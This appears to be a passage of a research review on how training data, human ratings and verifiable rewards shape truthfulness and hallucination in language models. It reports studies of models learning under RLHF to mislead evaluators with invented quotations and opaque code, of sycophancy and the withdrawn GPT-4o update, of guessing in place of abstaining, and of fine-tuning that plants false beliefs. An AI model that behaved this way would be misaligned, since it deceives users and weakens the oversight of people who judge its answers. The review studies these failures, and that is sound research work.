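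TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so newer models may have trained on them. A model can also exploit a pattern in the test, since many questions rest on a false assumption and the right answer is often "no". Researchers still use it to compare small models trained on known data.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that a model trained on the misconceptions can still answer such questions correctly because it learns to tell groups of writers apart. Encyclopaedias and science agencies tend to be right about the same things and to write in similar ways. A model that groups them together has learned a truthful "persona", and can apply it to topics on which it has seen less text.

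To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the other 20%, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not help. Since the training and test questions concern unrelated facts, the fine-tuning must have changed something more general, possibly a persona or a habit of saying "no". On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. False fine-tuning clearly lowered it, to 31%.

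Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations written by invented "agents". Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one of them true. When some agents used the true meanings consistently, a model that had seen an agent be truthful on three operators gave a high probability to the true answer on a fourth, which it had never seen that agent use. The model did not generalize this way when each agent was right about different operators. Because the labels were arbitrary, the same mechanism would work just as well for a group of agents who shared false beliefs. The mechanism explains how a model can separate two kinds of text, but not why it should answer like the truthful kind.

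Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work out how much a model gains from such a separation. Suppose that statements come in pairs, and that both are true with probability ρ and both are random otherwise. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first statement and adjust its prediction of the second. With many possible answers, this saves on average

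H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per pair, or 1 bit when half the pairs are true and 0.08 when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough. With ρ at 99%, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 its internal states began to separate true pairs from false ones.

Evidence that real falsehoods cluster in this way is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same news article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label covers events the article itself reports as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, so the count is weak evidence of clustering in false reporting. In a more direct test, they had Llama 3 8B complete statements about which language a person speaks. After two false statements of the same kind, the correct completion was about 4.5 times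 less probable than after two true ones. A model that can recognise false text therefore also tends to continue it with more falsehoods.

### Training on false documents

False text might have less effect on a model that has already learned the facts about a subject. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presented one false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This was done for 24 claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

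Models trained on the plausible false claims treated most of them as true. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. Models mostly kept to such claims through four rounds of argument with another model. They also did so when a prompt told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They were less consistent about claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the model assigned to the false version before fine-tuning explained nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the fine-tuning worked.

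This suggests that a model gets some protection from a false claim when the rest of the training text contradicts it. Krestnikov's false rules were self-contained, so they lacked this contradiction. The protection is weakest for obscure facts such as Solheim's birthday, because little else depends on them. The experiment also presented false claims in an unusually concentrated form, whereas pretraining data would normally include documents that state the true claim.

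### Marking and filtering sources

People discount claims from sources they distrust, and a model might learn to do the same. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, each marked with one of two random strings of characters. Statements with one string agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two markers but no questions. The model learned slightly but consistently more from statements with the reliable marker, although nothing in the second round showed which statements were right. The effect grew with model size. In one test, however, the model learned more from statements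 with an unfamiliar marker than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

More natural signs of reliability had less effect in the fine-tuning experiments of Slocum and colleagues. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no strong differences between the versions. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the false belief somewhat on some tests. It mattered most that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

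Developers can also supply the source explicitly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. The model did not have to predict the domain name. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. That gap could be due to chance, because there was only one training run per method and the test has fewer than a thousand questions.

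The usual alternative is to filter the data. When Gao and colleagues used a classifier to keep the best 70% of a larger pool of documents, the model trained on them scored 37.8% on TruthfulQA, about the same as with domain names. Such classifiers score a text's general quality rather than its accuracy, so a well-written misconception can pass. An advantage of domain names is that the poorer text stays in the training data, but the model can treat it differently. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense knowledge when the address of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But training with meaningless codes in place of the names worked too, which suggests that the names mainly show which documents belong together.

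Later work found narrower benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with different kinds of information in front of each document. Full web addresses raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points without them. Labels giving each page's educational quality did not help. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao's two-stage method, possibly because they used different data and tests. Experiments on artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggest why the benefit depends on long prompts. A model trained with source labels gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from the text itself, so it can do worse when a prompt is short and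 has no label.

Models respond to named sources when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Naming two users above a single copy of the table had much less effect, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79%. These experiments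 tested how trained models use information in their prompts, so they don't show that training gives more weight to a claim from a government website.

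## Demonstrations and ratings by people

Developers cannot check every page of a pretraining corpus, but they can pay people to write or judge thousands of answers. These demonstrations and ratings convey a fact such as Ingrid Solheim's birthday only if the annotator looked it up. Demonstrations can also cause a model to make errors even when they are all correct.

### Demonstrations of facts the model has not learned

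Suppose an annotator looks up a date in a parish transcript and writes "14 March 1871", which the model did not learn in pretraining. The model can lower its loss by memorising the date or by becoming more likely to state a date in answer to similar questions. Each date appears only once in the fine-tuning data, but thousands of examples contain a confident answer, so training reinforces the habit of answering far more than any single fact. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023.

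Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of how fine-tuning on new facts affects a model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first estimated what Google's PaLM 2-S knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, and they counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

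The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had memorised them all. A model trained only on unknown facts then got 56% of the questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, compared with 96% at the earlier stopping point. Across all the runs, test accuracy in percent followed

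accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model had learned to answer, each as a share of the training set (R² = 0.86). Learning an unknown fact therefore cost slightly more than learning to answer with a known one gained.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions the model could not answer. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on correct answers to trivia questions, it made up more answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they changed the labels on the unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model instead gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model's abstentions were unrelated to what it knew. In a multiple-choice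 version, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, and the model divided its guesses on unfamiliar test questions between B and C.

The best label for a question depends on what the model being trained knows, which an annotator cannot see. Training on answer keys causes the same problem as training on human demonstrations. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on reference answers raised its average share of wrong answers across four question sets from 53% to 75%, because the model stopped abstaining.

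### Why new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model forget facts it knew, which a habit of guessing doesn't explain. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. When the training set contained only facts it knew, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

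They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model had just learned to answer everything, or had run out of storage, the codes should have lowered accuracy as much as the names did.

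Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with overlapping directions, much as Smith and colleagues explained the limits of recall. Suppose the network represents each subject as a vector k. A training step on a new subject changes the scores of answers about an old subject in proportion to

η · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and the bracket is the dot product of the two vectors. Bergadena's vector overlaps with Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. With 10,000 new facts and four kinds of name, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the overlap increased. The theory predicts that order but not the sizes.

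Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts during fine-tuning by freezing a copy of the model after one pass over those facts and penalising later changes in output probabilities relative to that copy. The model still learned the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell only about 2 points. Updating only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. These experiments measured accuracy only on questions the model could once answer, so they do not show whether either method reduces guessing on unfamiliar ones.

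Developers can also remove the unfamiliar claims from the demonstrations. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 crowd-written answers into single claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall each one. A stronger model wrote five questions per claim, and the base model answered each question twice. The researchers kept a claim if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. The stronger model then rewrote each demonstration without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

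When the researchers asked for biographies of 500 people, Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims made by a model trained on the original answers and 56% of those made by a model trained on the rewritten ones. The published figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of familiar claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed. Support was 39% when none of the claims were familiar, 40% when half were, and 52% when all were. Nearly all the gain came from removing the remaining unfamiliar half, and the model's refusals rose from 13 to 214 at the same step. Perhaps only then could the model learn to associate refusals with unfamiliar material, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. The fully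 familiar demonstrations also contained more claims each, which the researchers could not control.

### From comparisons to a reward

Ratings avoid one problem with demonstrations, since the model practises on answers it wrote itself. The standard way to turn raters' choices between two answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

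P(y is preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ is the logistic function. Developers train a reward model, usually another language model with a single number as its output, to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the best-fitting difference between their scores is log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about when Ingrid Solheim was born. Answer A is "I think it was 14 March 1871, but I'm not certain", and answer B is "Ingrid Solheim was born on 9 June 1871". None of them checks the date, and 70 choose B because it is more direct. The fitted reward for B exceeds the reward for A by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if 9 June were the right date.

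If a share c of the raters find the transcript and choose A, while the rest still favour B by 70 to 30, B's share of the votes is 0.7(1 − c). B therefore keeps the higher reward until more than two sevenths of the raters (about 29%) find the transcript. If 40% find it, A's reward is higher by 0.32. The reward measures what convinces the raters, so it favours the truth only when enough of them can and do find it.

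Training against this reward can make the model more one-sided than its raters. The usual objective maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means stronger optimisation, then rescales the results to sum to 1 (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). If A and B start out equally likely, B gets 70% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 93% at β = 3.

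The reward model may not correct the raters' mistakes, because it may not know the facts either. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training set were correct, the reward model scored other unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they were, and when they were all incorrect, it scored others as incorrect. Scores that were too high did more harm in later reinforcement learning than scores that were too low.

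### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a Python program. The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

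Researchers hired 35 people for a reading task and 10 computing and engineering students for a programming task to judge answers to 250 questions each. The researchers didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and paid them more for correct judgments. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often afterward.

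| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an increase means its wrong answers became more persuasive. The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that sounded authoritative, and it contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but sometimes passed every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on those programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

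When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. However, evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes around fifteen minutes to read, and only ten minutes for a program. The models were also small and are now old, so the figures are better evidence that a flawed reward can have this effect than of how often it does today.

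### Assertive and agreeable answers

Other studies have examined which features of an answer sway raters. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people notice fewer factual errors in answers written in an assertive tone. The most studied bias is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user or flatters them when it should disagree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The researchers also tested five assistants trained with human feedback. When a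 user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples made another model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, where corrections had the higher average reward.

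The reward can be higher for corrections on average even if raters prefer an agreeing reply in most comparisons, because the fitted scores average log-odds rather than votes. Suppose an agreeing reply gets 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections, but only 1% against a tenth that quotes a source the raters can read. Its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward even though the agreeing reply won 54% of the votes.

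*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent measurement, found a weaker bias towards validating the user than the early work suggested. It used a language model to grade how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The grader agreed with people's labels on about 92% of test items. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference was harmless, since the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets when the user's factual claim was valid. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured validation by 23 points when the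 user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted such claims.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter. Sycophancy can also come from the prompt. When they put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. Small biases in the ratings still matter, because optimisation can enlarge them. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data, and optimisation at β = 3 turns a preference of that size from even odds into odds of nearly three to one in its favour.

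### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It wrote that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

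Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But their instructions covered tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy, and the model's developer released the new version because users liked it in trials. Users' approval had helped cause the sycophancy, so another test of their approval was unlikely to reveal it.

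People who click thumbs up or thumbs down are judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this makes the bias worse, because a rater who shares the misconception in a question will mistake agreement for accuracy. Chatbot Arena voters also write their own questions, and their strong preference for replies that validate invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, though the three datasets differ in many other ways. OpenAI's account is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it concerns emotional validation more than false statements of fact.

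### When ratings reduce errors

RLHF has also made models more truthful on some tests. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to 41% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 21% for a version trained only on demonstrations. On tasks with a supplied text, however, it made up information in 17% of cases, less than GPT-3's 41% but about twice the demonstration-only version's 8%.

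Newer results are just as mixed. Becker and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from before and after a stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In biographies, the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230 and their share of all claims from 31% to 46%, although refusals also rose from 9 to 200. On a broader set of 500 topics, the share of supported claims fell from 78% to 77%. Most of the comparisons for this stage came from models, so the result is stronger evidence for the training method than for human ratings. Wei and colleagues tested two models without access to documents and found that RLHF slightly raised the average share of wrong answers for both. Hu and colleagues describe the effect of RLHF on hallucination as still debated.

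Raters judge more accurately when they have more to check against. Three to five people per question, with no time limit, produced the answer key for Wen's reading task, while the timed evaluators misjudged over 40% of the answers even before RLHF. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model called WebGPT to collect references as it browsed, so that raters could check its claims without doing the research themselves. References help only if raters open them, since Wen's reading model learned to get approval with invented quotations.

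Web search does not replace expertise. On GPQA, a 2023 set of four-option science questions, specialists in the field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question and had full access to the web. Critiques written by a model can help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred a trained model's critiques of code to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with it. Debate between models is a more elaborate way to help raters.

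### Written feedback from experts

There are too few experts to rate the roughly hundred thousand outputs that a training run may need. But an expert who explains a judgment supplies much more information than one who only chooses between two outputs. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far written explanations can reduce the number of outputs an expert has to read.

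A stronger model acted as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments. The expert critiqued and scored a sample of outputs. A weaker model learned to imitate these critiques and scores, and supplied the reward for all other outputs. Every few hundred training steps, the expert reviewed new outputs and the researchers retrained the weaker grader, so that the model being trained could not exploit the grader's mistakes for long.

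Ye and Benton compared the method's improvement with the improvement from having the expert score every output. For stories, the method achieved about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For experiment plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. Another method added guidance based on the expert's reports to the grader's prompt without retraining the grader. It achieved at most about 35% of the improvement in either task, and for experiment plans it was no better than using the weak grader with no expert help (39%).

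The written explanations mattered more than the scores. In the story task, a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the largest run, became misleading within 200 training steps of each update. Critiques without scores worked as well as full reports.

These results come from one or two runs per method on two tasks whose answers can't be factually right or wrong, and a human expert might be less consistent than a model. The benefit of written feedback probably depends on how widely each comment applies. A comment that a story's ending resolves nothing can help a grader judge many other stories, but a note that the register gives someone's birthday as 14 March doesn't help check other people's birthdays. Written feedback may therefore be more useful for teaching general habits, such as admitting uncertainty or checking a source, than for correcting isolated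 facts.

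## Reinforcement learning against reference answers

A rater who has not looked up a person's birthday can only judge how an answer reads. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on whether the answer matches a reference answer, so a confident tone does not increase it. The model may still learn to guess, depending on the rewards for a wrong answer and for "I don't know".

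### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks when Ingrid Solheim was born and allows the model to say that it doesn't know. The model writes four replies, each with some reasoning before the final answer. The answers are "14 March 1871", "9 June 1871", "2 May 1868" and "I don't know". A matcher compares each with the reference answer, "14 March 1871". The simplest reward is binary, giving 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, so training lowers the probability of "I don't know" just as it does for the wrong dates.

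A ternary reward separates them by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the group-relative advantages for this group and for a second group, in which another wrong date replaces the correct date.

| Replies in the group | Reward | Right date | "I don't know" | Each wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
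| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Binary | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Ternary | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The advantage of an abstention depends on the other replies in its group. In a group with three correct dates and one "I don't know", the abstention has an advantage of −1.73 under the ternary reward, so training discourages abstaining on questions the model can answer.

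The update then applies a reply's advantage to every token in it, including the reasoning, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to the right date even if the date was a lucky guess. For each token, the update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it ignores any further gain once that ratio differs from 1 by more than a set limit, often 20%.

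### Matching answers to the key

The matcher has to accept "March 14th, 1871" when the reference answer writes the same date differently. The simplest matchers compare strings, sometimes against a list of accepted variants. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked such a matcher on 240 hand-labelled replies to trivia questions. It agreed with the labels on 83.8% of them, while a language model grader agreed on 97.1%. On a further 60 replies chosen because the two graders disagreed, the string matcher was right on only 10%.

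These errors do more damage when wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but the matcher rejects 40% of its right answers because of their wording. Then 48% of its answers earn +1 and 52% earn −1, so the model would score higher on average by always abstaining, if abstaining earns 0. Something like this may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced the model grader in their TruthRL experiments with a rule-based one. The trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right.

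A matcher that marks answers only right or wrong handles partial answers badly. If the reference answer is a full date in March 1871, the answer "March 1871" is true and useful, but the matcher must either give it full credit or score it the same as an invented date. If it gets no credit, the model earns more reward on average by making up a day, since the guess will sometimes be right.

Model graders handle paraphrases well, but they sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible, and training can reinforce those errors. Wei and colleagues trained a model with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader, then scored its answers with graders from three model families. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones ranged from 35.6 to 39.7 percentage points across the graders, so the model had not simply learned to satisfy one grader, although all three could still accept the same wrong answers.

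### When guessing pays

Let q be the chance that the model's answer is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer, the expected reward for answering is

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when q > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answering pays if q exceeds | Expected reward at q = 60% | Expected reward at q = 20% |
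|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −2.2 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing a birthday at random scores on average 1/365 of a point more than saying "I don't know". With a penalty of c = 3, a model that is 60% sure should decline to answer. The threshold assumes that the model has a usable estimate of q, its probability of being correct, and that training has found the best policy. The reward doesn't guarantee either.

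### The case against current benchmarks

The same arithmetic applies to tests. Kalai and colleagues proved that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

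"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that evaluations encourage hallucinations by influencing what developers select. OpenAI's summary of the paper acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but developers use scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. A method that replaces wrong answers with abstentions therefore looks useless, or harmful if it also loses a few right answers. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

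Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination benchmarks will help, because the main leaderboards would outweigh them. They propose adding a penalty c for wrong answers to the existing tests and stating it in each question, so that the model can work out when a guess is worthwhile. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls this an open rubric. It presents the penalty to the model as partial credit for abstaining, since giving t = c/(1 + c) for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one leads to the same decisions.

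One test of grading with a stated penalty used four models, the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered accuracy for all four models; GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

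The experiment supports penalizing wrong answers more clearly than it supports stating the penalty in the prompt. The method also raised every model's score when the penalty was 1 and the prompt did not mention it, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.28. It appeared to help with a stated penalty of zero too, but the researchers had changed it for that case to choose the better of two answers without abstaining. An open rubric makes it possible to test whether one model can adapt to different stakes. None of the four models adapted well. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain from every question.

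### Replies, and what has changed

Moon's experiments respond directly to the proposal. They cover 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they measure separately whether the models abstain and whether their abstention depends on the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate slightly, by 0.8 points. Without the line, the higher threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

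The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only reason. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. The larger commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so this may be a weakness of small models. Either way, a rise in abstentions under an open rubric doesn't show that a model has understood the rubric.

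Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess March".

Evaluations have only partly changed. The journal version, published in April 2026, still found that most popular benchmarks reward guessing. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after the preprint, penalises wrong answers and counts towards its publisher's Intelligence Index, but its prompt does not state the penalty.

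The Intelligence Index can also lower a model's score for answering more questions correctly. If a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions turns one abstention into a right answer, the gain in accuracy, which has a 10% weight, adds 0.10 points to the index. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, rises from 12/21 to 12/20 and subtracts 0.14 points.

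### What a ternary reward gains and gives up

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the ternary reward with a penalty of 1. The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. In the table, "wrong" is a share of all questions, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

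| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| RLVR, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| RLVR, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers and also the most wrong ones, because the model stopped abstaining. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered the rate of wrong answers by 42.8 points and the rate of right answers by 5.7 points. The ternary reward is therefore better unless the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 13% of the benefit of a right one. Its accuracy was only 1.1 points lower than that of prompting alone.

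The loss of accuracy varied with the model and the task. With the ternary reward, Qwen 2.5 7B was 4 points less accurate than with prompting alone and 10 points less than with the binary reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the trained Llama model was right on 8% and wrong on 16%, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. When the models could read retrieved documents, the ternary reward raised Llama's accuracy from 38% to 44% and cut its wrong answers from 54% to 19%. With the binary reward, Llama was right on 52% and wrong on 48%.

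Wei and colleagues also looked at the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of these and was wrong on the rest, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them. This is better evidence of selective caution than the averages, because a model that abstained at random would not abstain more often on these questions than on others.

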